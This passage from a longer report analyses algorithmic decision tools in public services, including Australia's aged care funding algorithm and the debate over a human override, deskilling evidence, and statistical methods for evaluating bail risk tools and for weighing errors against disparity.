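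The Ombudsman did not test the algorithm's clinical accuracy or establish how often people received a wrong result. Some accounts of the report suggest stronger findings, such as Orange City Life's, which describes many of the algorithm's results as inappropriate. The report does include troubling complaints. Social Mag's *Aide à domicile* (2026) mentions a woman with a progressive neurological disease who faced a wait of ten to eleven months, but rightly adds that one family's complaint is not a statistical evaluation.

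Anderson's criticisms were mainly about law, transparency and administration. He said the public could not find out how the answers produced a result, and called the tool a "technological black box". In an internal email of October 2025, an official had written that it was not a black box model and that independent experts could examine it. The same official acknowledged that the Aged Care Rules left out the regression equations for compounding factors, which combine several weighted factors into one number. The tool could therefore be simple enough for an expert to understand but still be a black box to anyone who hadn't seen the equations.

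The department published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October. Anderson welcomed this but said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use the information to reproduce the results. He also found that the department had not followed two recommendations from the public inquiry into Robodebt, an earlier automated scheme that had wrongly calculated welfare debts. One was to provide a way to seek review, plain-language explanations and public access to the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions. The other was to have a body monitor and audit such decisions.

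The department cited trials and consultations in support of the tool, but Anderson concluded that these concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. He said that a reasonable person would "lack confidence that the system is in fact fair and consistent". This is a problem for the department, which had given up human discretion largely to gain consistency.

One of the ombudsman's ten recommendations was to change the law so that delegates could substitute their own decision when a result was clinically inappropriate or against the older person's best interests. The department noted this recommendation and pointed to a narrower escalation process for complex cases. He also found that the department had not checked whether all assessors had the clinical qualifications they were supposed to have, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm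 unfair*. An override is less likely to improve a decision if the person using it lacks the necessary training.

### The political response

The government made several concessions in 2026 without restoring the override. In June it announced a priority pathway for people with motor neurone disease, after the tool had repeatedly underestimated how urgently they needed help. By early July the Senate had passed an opposition bill to restore the override, although the government voted against it. Egan (2026), in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*, reports that the aged care minister, Sam Rae, promised a mechanism of his own. The bill had stalled by August, according to Aged Care Insite (2026).

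The government first introduced an escalation pathway for complex cases. Liao reports that assessors could change the information in the tool but that the algorithm still determined the funding. On 16 October the government announced a further review route for exceptional circumstances, which it expects to open in January 2027. An independent review of the algorithms is due to report in the first half of that year. The new route will restore some professional authority only if the reviewer can replace the result, rather than just correct the entries and rerun the algorithm.

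In November 2026 a Senate committee went further than the government. Its interim report made 19 recommendations, including a change in the law to allow human intervention at the point of assessment, according to Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*, a summary of an ABC news story. Labor senators, whose party is in government, reserved their comments for the final report. The committee was due to finish on 24 November 2026, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Support at Home Program*, but extended its inquiry by a year.

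The tool's own effects are hard to isolate because the committee was examining the whole programme, including charges and prices. The same problem arises with the Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home Program Senate inquiry* (2026), which lists the tool alongside co-payments, rising prices and reliance on hardship processes as causes of faster decline and earlier entry into residential care or hospital.

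### How discretion moves into the data

Officials who can't override an algorithm's result can sometimes influence it through the answers they enter. Suppose a form asks whether someone needs help with bathing "sometimes" or "always", and the assessor knows that "always" leads to a higher funding level. An assessor who thinks the lower level is unsafe may choose "always" for someone whose needs vary from day to day. It can be hard to tell whether that answer is a reasonable interpretation or a false entry.

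Michael Lipsky's *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) argued that teachers, police officers and welfare workers in effect make policy through their everyday decisions, because rules rarely fit every case and they never have enough time. *Technologies of Crime Prediction* (2021), by Sarah Brayne and Angèle Christin, used fieldwork in a large US police department and a criminal court to examine how such workers respond to algorithms. Both police and court staff worried that the technology would make their skills less valuable and help managers watch them. Some used the tools as little as possible, while others obscured the data. Brayne and Christin concluded that the algorithms had moved discretion to less visible parts of the organisation instead of removing it.

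Fieldwork can describe these practices in detail but can't establish how common they are. Data from Colombia provide better evidence of scale, although the motives there were probably political. The government used a points formula, based on household interviews, to decide who qualified for welfare programmes. In *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (2011), Adriana Camacho and Emily Conover examined how many households received each score. After local officials learned the formula, far more households scored just on the qualifying side of the threshold than just on the other side. Poverty would not change so abruptly at a threshold the government chose, so someone was probably adjusting the answers. The gap was larger where mayoral elections were more competitive.

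The Colombian study points to a drawback of publishing an algorithm's rules. Applicants need the rules to challenge a mistake, but staff can also use them to choose answers that produce the result they want. Instead of keeping the formula secret, the Australian department could look for an unusual number of assessments just above a funding threshold, or have a second assessor repeat a random sample of assessments. Counting overrides would not detect the problem, because changing an answer is not recorded as an override.

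Adjusting answers may help someone the formula serves badly, but it makes support depend on how willing the assessor is to bend the rules. It also distorts the data. If assessors often record moderate needs as severe to obtain adequate funding, people with severe needs will appear to manage on that amount. Anyone who uses this data to revise the formula may then set the funding for truly severe needs too low.

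### When judgement becomes confirmation

Staff may also stop using discretion they formally have. From 2014, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined the kinds of help available to them. Counsellors could change the result but did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases, according to *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, 2015). They may have lacked time, feared a supervisor's reaction or believed the computer was objective. They may also have agreed with most of the results, or already chosen answers that would give the result they wanted.

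Agreeing with the algorithm is also less work when officials must explain only their overrides, as in Kentucky. Under the Australian arrangement, overrides are also monitored. An office could reduce the imbalance by asking officials for a short reason in a random sample of all cases, whether or not they agreed with the algorithm.

Workload also affects professional judgement. In *Clinical staff leaving Single Assessment System jobs as in-person assessments abandoned*, Egan (2026) interviewed two experienced Australian assessors who had resigned. They complained of cut corners, poor training and unrealistic expectations about how many assessments they could complete. Two people who resigned are unlikely to be typical, but their complaints would matter even if assessors could override the tool, because an assessor who rushes through an interview is less likely to notice what the tool has missed.

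### Do people lose skills they no longer use?

The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. AI systems can mark suspicious areas on the screen during the examination. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues asked whether doctors who had used such a system became worse at finding growths without it.

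A study of four colonoscopy centres in Poland compared the three months before they introduced AI, at the end of 2021, with the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The study measured the adenoma detection rate, which is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

| | Examinations | Adenoma detection rate |
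|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI, examinations without it | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI, examinations with it | 734 | 25.3% |

The rate in unaided examinations fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. A decline remained after the researchers adjusted for factors such as the patients' age and sex.

The study was observational, however, and other things may have changed at the same time. After AI was introduced, the examination date determined whether doctors used it, so they could not save it for difficult patients. The comparison between the periods before and after its introduction had no similar safeguard. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, and busier doctors may have been more tired or hurried.

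The last row of the table is another reason for caution, because even with AI, doctors found adenomas in a smaller share of examinations than they had before its introduction. Loss of skill could explain this if the AI made up for only part of it. So could a heavier workload or patients with fewer adenomas, since either could lower both of the later rates. A stronger study would randomly assign doctors to start using AI or continue without it, then compare how well both groups worked unaided. The Polish result also doesn't show whether three months of AI use has a lasting effect or whether the doctors would recover after a few weeks without it.

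Aviation offers some evidence about which skills fade. Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a flight simulator. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand reasonably well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising failed instruments. If that also holds for office work, an assessor might remember how to conduct an interview but become worse at weighing the answers. The study was small, and flying differs from assessing people in many ways.

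### When algorithms improve unaided judgement

People can also learn from an algorithm and then perform better without it. Professional players of the board game Go, for example, train with AI but do not use it during tournament games. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed 5.8 million moves from 1950 to 2021. After AI systems began to beat the best humans in 2016, the quality of players' moves improved, and players made more moves that nobody had tried before. The study used an AI system to judge quality, so some of the improvement may come from memorising moves that AI systems prefer. But those moves win games, and players still have to choose them on their own.

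An experiment with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey found that a chatbot's design affected how much it harmed their learning. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Bastani and colleagues gave some students an ordinary chatbot for mathematics practice and others a version designed to give hints without revealing answers. Both groups did much better during practice than students without a chatbot. In a later exam without AI, the students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had never had one. The version with hints largely avoided this harm but did not clearly improve exam results. The students were learning a skill for the first time, so the results may apply better to trainees than to experienced professionals.

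Go players can learn from AI partly because they choose a move first, compare it with the AI's choice and soon see who wins. Few public officials get feedback like that. A home care assessor sees the algorithm's funding level but may never learn how the person manages at home. In such jobs, officials may learn to predict the algorithm's output without getting better at judging cases.

### What an override can restore

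A right to override the result would restore the authority that Australian assessors lost in November 2025. It would also reduce the pressure to adjust answers, since an assessor could record a person's needs accurately and then explain openly why the funding level was wrong. Consistency would probably fall somewhat, because two assessors who entered the same answers could again reach different decisions. Requiring a clinical reason for each override and reviewing a sample of them could limit that.

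We don't know whether funding decisions would become more accurate. If errors in both directions are equally serious, assessors would have to be right in more than half of their overrides, and we can't tell from the Ombudsman's report whether they would be. Assessors may well recognise a rapidly worsening illness that the form captures badly, but they may also favour people who describe their problems well.

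The right to override an algorithm's result is not enough to ensure that staff exercise judgement. Polish counsellors had the right to change results and hardly ever used it. Assessors would also need enough time, access to the reasons for the result, and managers who do not treat every disagreement as a mistake. Call screeners in Allegheny County do depart from a risk score even though they need a supervisor's permission, so restricting overrides does not necessarily reduce the job to confirming the score.

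A legal right cannot restore a faded skill. Officials who can no longer assess a case unaided will struggle to recognise when an override is needed, and those who rarely disagree with the algorithm get little practice. Employers would have to provide that practice separately, for example by asking assessors to write down their own choice of funding level before they see the algorithm's result. Doctors could do some examinations without AI, and their hospitals could track how many growths they find.

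## How can the effects be measured?

To judge whether an algorithm improved an office's decisions, researchers need to know what officials would have decided without it, and what would then have happened to the people affected. They can't observe either, so they compare periods, officials or groups of cases, and each kind of comparison can be misleading.

### Before and after

The simplest study compares decisions from the year before an algorithm is adopted with those from the year after. This is weak evidence because other things usually change too. New Orleans and Lucas County, Ohio, adopted the Public Safety Assessment, the tool used in Dane County, as part of wider programmes to reduce the number of people in jail. According to the Center for Justice Innovation's *Less Jail, More Safety?* (2026), these programmes also included diversion schemes, which send people to treatment in the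 community instead of jail. If the jail population fell, a before-and-after comparison couldn't show whether the tool or the diversion schemes had reduced it. Crime rates also changed over this period. CUNY ISLG's *The Impact of Jail Reduction Strategies on Community Safety* notes that violent crime was high across the United States just after the COVID-19 pandemic and has fallen since, so a tool adopted at the peak would seem to have reduced crime even if it had no effect.

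Dane County would have had the same problem without its randomised trial. On 3 January 2020, the county began printing the assessment for every eligible defendant in custody, as Clark-Bernhardt (2019) had announced in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*. Anyone who compared 2019 with 2020 would mistake the pandemic's effects on arrests, courts and jails from March onwards for effects of the printout.

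A comparison group helps separate a tool's effect from other changes over the same period. Suppose that detention falls from 30% to 25% in a county that adopts a tool, and from 30% to 26% in a neighbouring county that doesn't. The tool reduced detention by 1 percentage point instead of 5, provided that the two counties would otherwise have changed by the same amount. The Kentucky and Allegheny County studies used comparison groups within one place, such as reports of abuse that the county had to investigate anyway. Researchers can check whether the groups moved together before the change, but not whether they would have continued to do so without the tool.

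### Selective labels

Changes in decisions are easier to measure than changes in errors, because no one can observe whether a jailed defendant would have missed court if released. Suppose a judge hears 100 cases and releases 70 people, 14 of whom miss court and so count as wrongful releases. Any number of the 30 people in jail might have turned up if released, so the judge has also made between 0 and 30 wrongful detentions. The total number of errors is therefore between 14 and 44, and further study of the judge's own records will not narrow that range.

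Outcomes for released defendants can be a misleading guide to what detained defendants with similar records would have done. The judge may have jailed the detained defendants for a reason that isn't in the data, such as a packed suitcase mentioned in a police officer's account. If such private information is useful, the detained defendants are riskier than released defendants with the same record. If 20% of the released defendants miss court, assuming the same rate for the detained ones would then understate their risk and make the judge seem needlessly harsh. The assumption is accurate only if the judge's private information doesn't help predict who will miss court, and researchers are often trying to find out whether it does.

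Money bail makes the effects even harder to measure. Ben-Michael and colleagues explain that in Dane County, some people paid cash bail and went free, while others received a signature bond but stayed in jail because immigration or other authorities had asked the jail to hold them. Researchers can see how someone behaved after paying bail, but not how the same person would have behaved on a signature bond.

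### Unstated aims

A judge may also aim to prevent outcomes that the algorithm does not predict. Suppose an algorithm gives a man a 10% risk of missing court, and the judge jails him because he has threatened a witness. A study that records only missed court dates will count the decision as a probable prediction error, even though the judge may have agreed with the 10% estimate.

The law does not always settle which aims judges should consider. Imai and colleagues point out that Arizona and Iowa tell judges to consider both missed court dates and new crimes, and they list New York among the places that look only at the risk of missing court. Other accounts of New York's law include the risk of rearrest. Whether a judge there was right to release someone likely to shoplift but certain to come to court therefore depends on which reading of the law is used.

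Angelova, Dobbie and Yang chose a city where the law was unusually clear. To check whether judges had unstated aims, they repeated their analysis with different definitions of misconduct, including one that weighted each type by its cost to society. They also analysed defendants separately by race, age, education and seriousness of the charge. The results were similar each time, so an aim such as preventing violent crime in particular is unlikely to explain why most judges did worse than the algorithm. These checks can't detect aims that the researchers didn't think of or couldn't measure, such as protecting a particular witness.

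### Comparing lenient and strict judges

Researchers can use differences between judges to address the problem of selective labels, because a lenient judge releases people whom a strict judge would have jailed, and the outcomes for those people can then be observed. Kleinberg and co-authors used this method in their study of New York bail decisions.

Suppose two judges each hear 1,000 cases, and the court assigns the cases almost at random. The lenient judge releases 900 people, of whom 150 miss court. The strict judge releases 800, of whom 125 miss court. To test the algorithm, a researcher takes the 900 people whom the lenient judge released, ranks them by risk score and "detains" the 100 with the highest scores. Suppose 45 of those 100 missed court. The results are:

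| | Released | Missed court | Rate among those released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 900 | 150 | 16.7% |
| Strict judge | 800 | 125 | 15.6% |
| Lenient judge, then algorithm | 800 | 105 | 13.1% |

By jailing 100 more people than the lenient judge, the strict judge prevented 25 missed court dates, while the algorithm would have prevented 45. Strictness can't explain the difference, because the strict judge and the algorithm each leave 800 people free. The researcher knows every outcome because the lenient judge released everyone in the test.

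The comparison requires cases to be assigned to judges almost at random. If the lenient judge mostly hears cases on weekday mornings, when the charges are less serious, that judge's defendants will be lower-risk whatever the algorithm does. Researchers can check whether the judges' defendants have similar ages, charges and records, but not whether they differ in ways that nobody recorded.

The two judges must also be about equally good at using private information. The lenient judge has already jailed 100 people, perhaps because of information the algorithm didn't have, and the simulation keeps them in jail. If the lenient judge is better at this than the strict one, the remaining 900 people will be unusually safe, and the comparison will wrongly attribute that to the algorithm. In the example, only 20 missed court dates would erase the algorithm's whole advantage. If the lenient judge is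 worse at it, the comparison will make the algorithm look worse than it is.

Even if both assumptions hold, the last row describes a judge followed by an algorithm rather than an algorithm alone. It can't show what would happen if the algorithm released someone whom the lenient judge had jailed.

Angelova and colleagues avoid assuming that judges are equally skilled. They start with the people an algorithm would release, those whose risk scores are below some cut-off. Suppose one judge releases 80% of this group and 10% of those released commit misconduct, while another judge releases 90% and 11% commit misconduct. If the trend continues, releasing the whole group would produce a misconduct rate of 12%. The researchers can compare this estimate for the algorithm alone with the misconduct rate of a judge who has the same overall release rate.

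The method is weakest where it extends the trend to people whom every judge tends to jail. Angelova and colleagues therefore also tried a more cautious version, which follows the trend only as far as the most lenient judge and allows for any outcome beyond that. If that judge released 95% of the group and 11.5% of those released committed misconduct, about 10.9 people in every 100 would be known to commit misconduct. All or none of the other 5 might do so, so the algorithm's rate would lie between 10.9% and 15.9%. This version produced similar findings.

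### Mistakes that no trade-off can explain

Rambachan's method also uses near-random assignment, but it makes weaker assumptions about judges. It looks for decisions that could not be justified by any view of how many harmless people it is worth jailing to prevent one missed court date. It does not assume that judges share the same view or are equally skilled.

Suppose a strict judge would release 70 of 100 defendants in their forties who all face the same charge, and 15 of those 70 would miss court. A researcher learns from a lenient judge's cases that if 95 people in such a group are released, 19 miss court. Depending on the other 5, between 19 and 24 of the 100 would therefore miss court if released. Since 15 of them are among the 70 the strict judge releases, between 4 and 9 are among the 30 the strict judge jails. At most 30% of those jailed would therefore have missed court.

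Suppose that the strict judge also releases many 20-year-olds facing the same charge, and that 40% of them miss court. If the judge released one more person in their forties and jailed one more 20-year-old, the number of people in jail would stay the same and missed court dates would fall on average. If the only aim is to balance missed court dates against detention, this pattern of releases is a mistake, however much the judge dislikes jailing people.

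The judge could still have a reason to treat the two ages differently, such as a belief that jail harms young people more. The researcher has to decide in advance which characteristics may affect the judge's aims and which should matter only for prediction, so unstated aims remain a problem.

The weaker assumptions make the answer less complete. If the lenient judge had released only 80 of the 100 people in their forties, the researcher would have known too little about the other 20 to draw a conclusion. Rambachan's estimate that at least 20% of New York's judges made systematic mistakes is therefore a minimum, and it doesn't show that the remaining judges predicted well.

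### How the Dane County trial measured errors

A randomised trial avoids most of these assumptions. In Dane County, a clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived. According to Imai and colleagues, commissioners received the Public Safety Assessment for even-numbered cases but not for odd-numbered ones. Prosecutors couldn't influence the number because only the clerk knew which numbers were pending.

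The interim analysis covers 1,891 people whose first hearing of the study took place in its first year. The 705 signature bonds in each group might suggest that the printout changed nothing. But it changed who received them, since commissioners agreed with the recommendation somewhat more often when they had seen it. The earlier version of the data gives these counts for new crimes:

| | Without printout | With printout | Change |
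|---|---|---|---|
| Hearings | 943 | 948 | |
| Signature bond, then a new crime | 211 (22.4%) | 202 (21.3%) | −1.1 points |
| Signature bond, no new crime | 494 (52.4%) | 503 (53.1%) | +0.7 points |
| Cash bail | 238 (25.2%) | 243 (25.6%) | +0.4 points |

An error here means either a signature bond followed by a new crime or cash bail for someone who would have committed no new crime on a signature bond. The table shows the first kind. The second can't be counted directly because of selective labels, but Ben-Michael and colleagues show that the printout's effect on it can still be calculated. Because printouts were assigned at random, the share of people who would commit no new crime on a signature bond should be the same in both groups. If the printout increased signature bonds for these people by 0.7 points, it must have reduced cash bail for them by the same amount.

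Wrongful releases fell by 1.1 points and wrongful cash bail by 0.7, a total drop in errors of about 1.7 points before rounding. With groups of this size, such a small difference could easily be due to chance. Ben-Michael and colleagues, who used updated data and adjusted for defendants' characteristics, also found no significant change, either overall or by race and gender. They describe the data as only slightly updated, but the share of people who missed court is 18% in their paper and 29% in the earlier one. The counts above are therefore more useful for explaining the method than for establishing the exact result.

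The method's definition of an error ignores whether cash bail prevents crime. If someone would commit a crime on either kind of bond, the method counts cash bail as correct even though it would not prevent the crime. Imai and colleagues try to separate these people from people whom bail would deter, but this requires stronger assumptions.

The trial also has weaknesses. Commissioners saw the printout in half of their hearings, so they may have learned what it tended to recommend and applied that in the other half, which would make its effect look smaller. The researchers used only each defendant's first hearing to limit such spillovers. The method also assumes that defendants did not know whether the commissioner had a printout, since knowing might have changed their behaviour. That is uncertain, because Danser and colleagues report that the lawyers on both sides received it too. The trial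 therefore measured the effect of giving a printout to everyone at the hearing, including any change in what the lawyers argued.

### What can the null result exclude?

The lack of a significant change doesn't show that the printout had no effect. A simple calculation from the counts in the table gives a 95% confidence interval for the change in the error rate, from a decrease of 9 percentage points to an increase of 5.5. This rules out the dramatic improvement that some advocates hoped for, but the printout could still be useful. Without it, commissioners made errors in between 22% and 48% of hearings, so preventing one error in ten would have reduced the rate by only 2 to 5 percentage points, which is too small a change to detect reliably with the interim data.

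The results for separate groups are less certain. By the same rough calculation, the margin of error is about 11 points either way for non-white people and 16 for women. Testing whether the printout affected racial fairness requires comparing its effects on white and non-white people, and the margin for that difference is about 15 points. The printout could therefore have noticeably changed racial disparities in errors without producing a statistically significant result.

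Patterns in small groups can also arise by chance. In the counts from Imai and colleagues, 79% of women received a signature bond without the printout and 84% with it, compared with 74% and 72% of men. They called the evidence of a growing gender gap only suggestive. Much of the rise among women came from non-white women, and the study included only 154 of them.

The interim data cover about 40% of the cases in the trial. With the full data, the margin of uncertainty for errors in new-crime cases would shrink from about 7 points to between 4 and 5. The final report by Danser and colleagues covers more cases and found no significant change in crime, missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness. But it compared defendants' outcomes, and if bail rarely affects behaviour, an unchanged crime rate can't establish whether decisions became more accurate.

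### Estimating the algorithm alone

No defendant in Dane County had a bond set by the algorithm alone, but the algorithm's recommendation is a fixed calculation, so researchers know what it would have been in every case. To compare the recommendations with the commissioners' decisions, they only need to look at the cases where the two disagreed.

In the hearings without a printout, commissioners gave signature bonds to 195 people for whom the algorithm would have recommended cash. The outcomes of these cases are known. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 45 of these people committed a new crime and 150 did not. The commissioners would have been wrong about 45 people and the algorithm about 150, so the algorithm would have made 105 more errors.

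The commissioners also demanded cash from 89 people for whom the algorithm would have recommended a signature bond. Nobody knows how those people would have behaved if released on a signature bond. For this group, the algorithm would have made 89 more errors than the commissioners if everyone would have committed a crime, and 89 fewer if no one would have. Overall, the algorithm therefore makes between 16 and 194 more errors than the commissioners, so it does worse even in the best case. If 78 of the 195 had committed a crime instead of 45, the range would run from 50 fewer errors to 128 more, and the comparison would be inconclusive. The range is a little narrower for the hearings with a printout, because commissioners demanded cash against the algorithm's advice less often there and fewer outcomes are unknown.

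Using the real outcomes, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the commissioners did better than the algorithm on new violent crimes as long as an unnecessary demand for cash was at least 0.35 times as bad as a wrongful release. For missed court dates the threshold was 1.63, so the commissioners' advantage there is less certain than the introduction to the paper's 2024 version suggests. That introduction reports that the algorithm made significantly more errors even when both kinds of error count equally.

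The result for violent crimes mostly reflects how often the algorithm recommended cash and how often commissioners demanded it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi warn that when under 5% of people reoffend, a model that always predicts no offence is right more than 95% of the time. Only about 5% of the people in the trial committed a new violent crime, so nearly every demand for cash counts as an error by this measure. The algorithm recommended cash in 36% of cases and commissioners demanded it in 25%. Giving everyone a signature bond would probably have produced fewer errors than either the algorithm or the commissioners did. To test whether commissioners were better at telling who was dangerous, researchers would have to compare them with the algorithm at the same release rate.

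Researchers can use the same data to evaluate algorithms that played no part in the trial. Ben-Michael and colleagues gave Llama 3, a language model from 2024, the facts behind each score and asked it whether to demand cash. Llama 3 was also harsher than the commissioners and made more errors. This result is weak evidence about more recent models, and Llama 3, unlike the commissioners, did not see the police officer's account.

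They also looked for kinds of cases where the printout would help. It seemed worth providing only for people with a violence flag and fairly high scores on both scales. Limiting it to them would have reduced errors about new crimes by just 1 percentage point.

### Auditing overrides by group

An office can check for unequal treatment by comparing how often officials override the algorithm for different groups. It should compare people with the same score and recommendation, and count harsher and more lenient overrides separately. If they are counted together, an official who is harsher than the algorithm towards 10% of Black applicants and more lenient towards 10% of white applicants has the same override rate for both groups. The office should also compare groups within each official's cases, since a gap across the whole office may only mean that strict officials see more people from one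 group.

Even a gap within one official's cases doesn't prove discrimination, because the official may have private information that differs between the groups. Comparing what happens after the decisions can help detect it. Suppose an official releases some defendants whom the algorithm recommended detaining, and 30% of the white defendants and 20% of the Black defendants then miss court. The official seems to have required a lower risk from Black defendants before releasing them.

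But the same figures can arise from equal standards. Suppose the official releases anyone whose risk is below 40%. The released white defendants all have a risk of 30%, while half of the released Black defendants have a risk of 5% and half have a risk of 35%. The average risks are 30% and 20%, although the official applied the same limit to everyone. To detect a double standard, the auditor would have to compare people close to the limit, but rarely knows who they are. The outcome check also can't be used for harsher overrides that put people in jail, because of selective labels.

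### Noise audits

In a noise audit, several officials judge the same files independently. Suppose 10 assessors read one application and 7 approve it. Of the 45 pairs, 21 disagree, so two assessors chosen at random would reach different decisions 47% of the time. If 9 of the 10 approve it after seeing an algorithm's advice, the figure falls to 20%.

The office would need many files, and it should decide at random which assessors see the algorithm's advice on each one. If assessors chose for themselves, those who used the algorithm might already be more alike in their judgments. To measure how much one assessor's judgments vary, the office can give that person some of the same files again a few weeks later with the names changed.

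A noise audit can't show whether the decisions are right, since all ten assessors would agree if they copied the same bad algorithm. The assessors also know that nobody's benefits depend on their answers. The audit may miss noise caused by a long queue or fatigue. It may also exaggerate noise, because the assessors see only a written file and meeting the applicant would have resolved some of their differences.

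Studying real cases avoids the artificial setting, but usually only one person decides each case. If cases are assigned to judges close to randomly, researchers can compare how often different judges detain people. Some of the variation will be due to chance. If every judge had a 30% chance of detaining each defendant, a judge who heard 100 cases could easily detain between 21 and 39 of them. Researchers who treated those differences as real would find inconsistency between identical judges.

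### Testing for private information

The most direct way to test whether an official knows something the algorithm doesn't is to ask for the official's forecast before they see the score. Suppose 400 older people have the same risk score for hospital admission, and their caseworkers say they are worried about 100 of them. If 30% of those 100 are later admitted, compared with 15% of the other 300, the caseworkers' judgement adds information to the score. If the rates are the same, it adds nothing for these people. Knebelmann and colleagues ran a similar test in Senegal when they added officials' valuations of houses to the algorithm's.

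That test needs outcomes for everyone, so it doesn't work directly for bail decisions. Angelova and colleagues instead tested whether judges did better than a model of their own decisions.

The test measures the combined effect of everything outside the recorded data, so a judge who fails it may still have known something useful. For example, a judge might notice that a defendant has a stable job but also react to his accent, and the errors caused by reacting to the accent could cancel the benefit of knowing about the job.

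Passing the test also does not mean that the office should let officials use what they know. If the algorithm leaves out race, an official who uses race to predict rearrest may do better than the algorithm, and the test would count that as valuable private information. The office has to find out what the official is relying on, for example by asking for written reasons and checking which of the facts cited predict outcomes. If the useful fact is lawful to use and easy to record, the office can add it to the algorithm's data. The official would then need to know something else to improve on the score.

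## How can gains in one respect be weighed against losses in another?

Data can show how many errors an arrangement prevents and how much it widens a gap between groups, but how much extra disparity to accept to prevent an error is a value judgement. An office can assign a value to each effect and add them up, rule out unacceptable arrangements before comparing the rest, or leave the values open and report at which values the preferred arrangement would change.

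A hypothetical benefits office shows how the methods differ. It handles applications from two groups of equal size whose members are equally likely to qualify. When officials decide alone, they make 100 errors per 1,000 applications, and the two groups' approval rates differ by 8 percentage points. When an algorithm advises them, they make 85 errors per 1,000 and the gap widens to 10 points.

### Adding up errors and disparity

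Let v be the number of errors that the office considers as bad as one point of disparity. The total harm is then

officials alone = 100 + 8v

officials with advice = 85 + 10v.

Advice prevents 15 errors but adds 2 points of disparity, so it is better only if a point of disparity counts as less than 7.5 errors. An office that counts each point as 3 errors gets a weighted total of 124 without advice and 115 with it, so it should use the advice. If each point counts as 10 errors, the totals are 180 and 185, and the officials should decide alone.

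In this office, closing a one-point gap means changing the outcome for 5 people per 1,000. If the office values a point at 7.5 errors, it therefore gives each of those outcomes the added weight of 1.5 ordinary errors. Those outcomes are already errors, so the total counts them twice, once as errors and again as part of the gap. That is reasonable if unequal treatment is a wrong in addition to the mistake, but the office should state that assumption.

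The calculation also treats all errors alike, and splitting them into two kinds can reverse the result:

| | Wrongful refusals | Wrongful grants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials alone | 40 | 60 | 8 points |
| Officials with advice | 55 | 30 | 10 points |

A wrongful refusal may leave someone unable to pay the rent. If the office considers it three times as bad as a wrongful grant, the weighted error total is 180 for the officials alone and 195 for the officials with advice. Advice is then the worse option even if the office ignores disparity. But if advice had cut wrongful refusals from 60 to 40 and raised wrongful grants from 40 to 45, the total would have fallen from 220 to 165. Advice would then be the better option unless the office considered a point of disparity worse than 27.5 wrongful grants.

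In a weighted sum, preventing enough errors outweighs a disparity of any size. Widening a gap from 9 points to 10 also counts the same as opening a one-point gap where there was none.

### Setting limits first

An office that does not want gains in one respect to offset losses in another can reject any arrangement that has too wide a gap or lacks an effective appeal, then choose the most accurate remaining one. Officials would decide alone if the limit on the gap were 9 points, but would use the advice if it were 12. A full rule with 70 errors and a 6-point gap would beat both arrangements on any weighted sum, but the office would reject it if nobody could change a wrong result. Legal minimums for human review work in the same way.

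Limits still involve a trade-off. An office that rejects the advice because of a 9-point limit accepts 15 more errors to avoid 2 points of disparity, as if it valued each point at more than 7.5 errors. With a limit, a small difference in the measured gap can also change the decision. If the gap is really 8 points but the office can measure it only to within 3 points, the same arrangement may pass one year and fail the next. A 5-point limit would rule out both of the original arrangements. That might push the office to design a better one, but applicants would still need decisions in the meantime.

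### Leaving the weights open

Break-even analysis finds the relative weight at which the ranking changes. In the original case, the analyst would tell the office that advice is better if a point of disparity is worth fewer than 7.5 errors. Someone who values a point at 2 errors and someone who values it at 5 can then both choose advice without agreeing on what a point is worth.

The same method works with two uncertain values. In the table above, if a wrongful refusal is k times as bad as a wrongful grant, advice wins when

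v < 15 − 7.5k,

with v now measured in wrongful grants. At k = 1 the threshold is 7.5, at k = 1.5 it is 3.75, and at k = 2 it is zero.

Adding another option can change which one is best. If requiring a supervisor's approval for overrides leads to 90 errors and a gap of 8.5 points, then unrestricted advice is best when v is below about 3.3, restricted overrides are best between 3.3 and 20, and having officials decide alone is best above 20. These two thresholds replace the original threshold of 7.5.

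The analyst should also carry any uncertainty in the measurements through to the break-even value. If advice widens the gap by between 1 and 4 points, the break-even value of v lies between 3.75 and 15 errors. Studies of real offices often can't establish whether the gap has widened at all, and if it has narrowed, advice is the better option at any value of v.

### Should accountability have a price?

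The argument for putting a monetary value on accountability is that offices already trade it against other things. An appeals unit that costs £500,000 a year and corrects 1,000 decisions spends £500 on each correction. If spending the same money on better records would prevent 2,000 errors, an office that keeps the appeals unit because it refuses to compare the two leaves 1,000 more people with wrong decisions.

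One objection to weighing accountability against accuracy is that the error count depends on accountability. An office that abolishes appeals will hear of fewer mistakes, so its decisions may seem to improve. The office also has an interest in giving accountability little weight, because it would have to answer the questions. Someone who receives a wrong decision is entitled to an explanation from a person who can correct it, even if the office has become more accurate for everyone else. If people can't challenge the office's decisions, they will also find it hard to challenge the weights it used to justify them.

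These objections are strongest against trading away the basic right to be given a reason for a decision and to have errors corrected. They are much weaker against putting a price on improvements beyond that right. An office can sensibly ask whether cutting the wait for an appeal from eight weeks to six is worth the money, but it makes more sense to treat the basic right as a limit on what can be traded.

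### How authority affects effort

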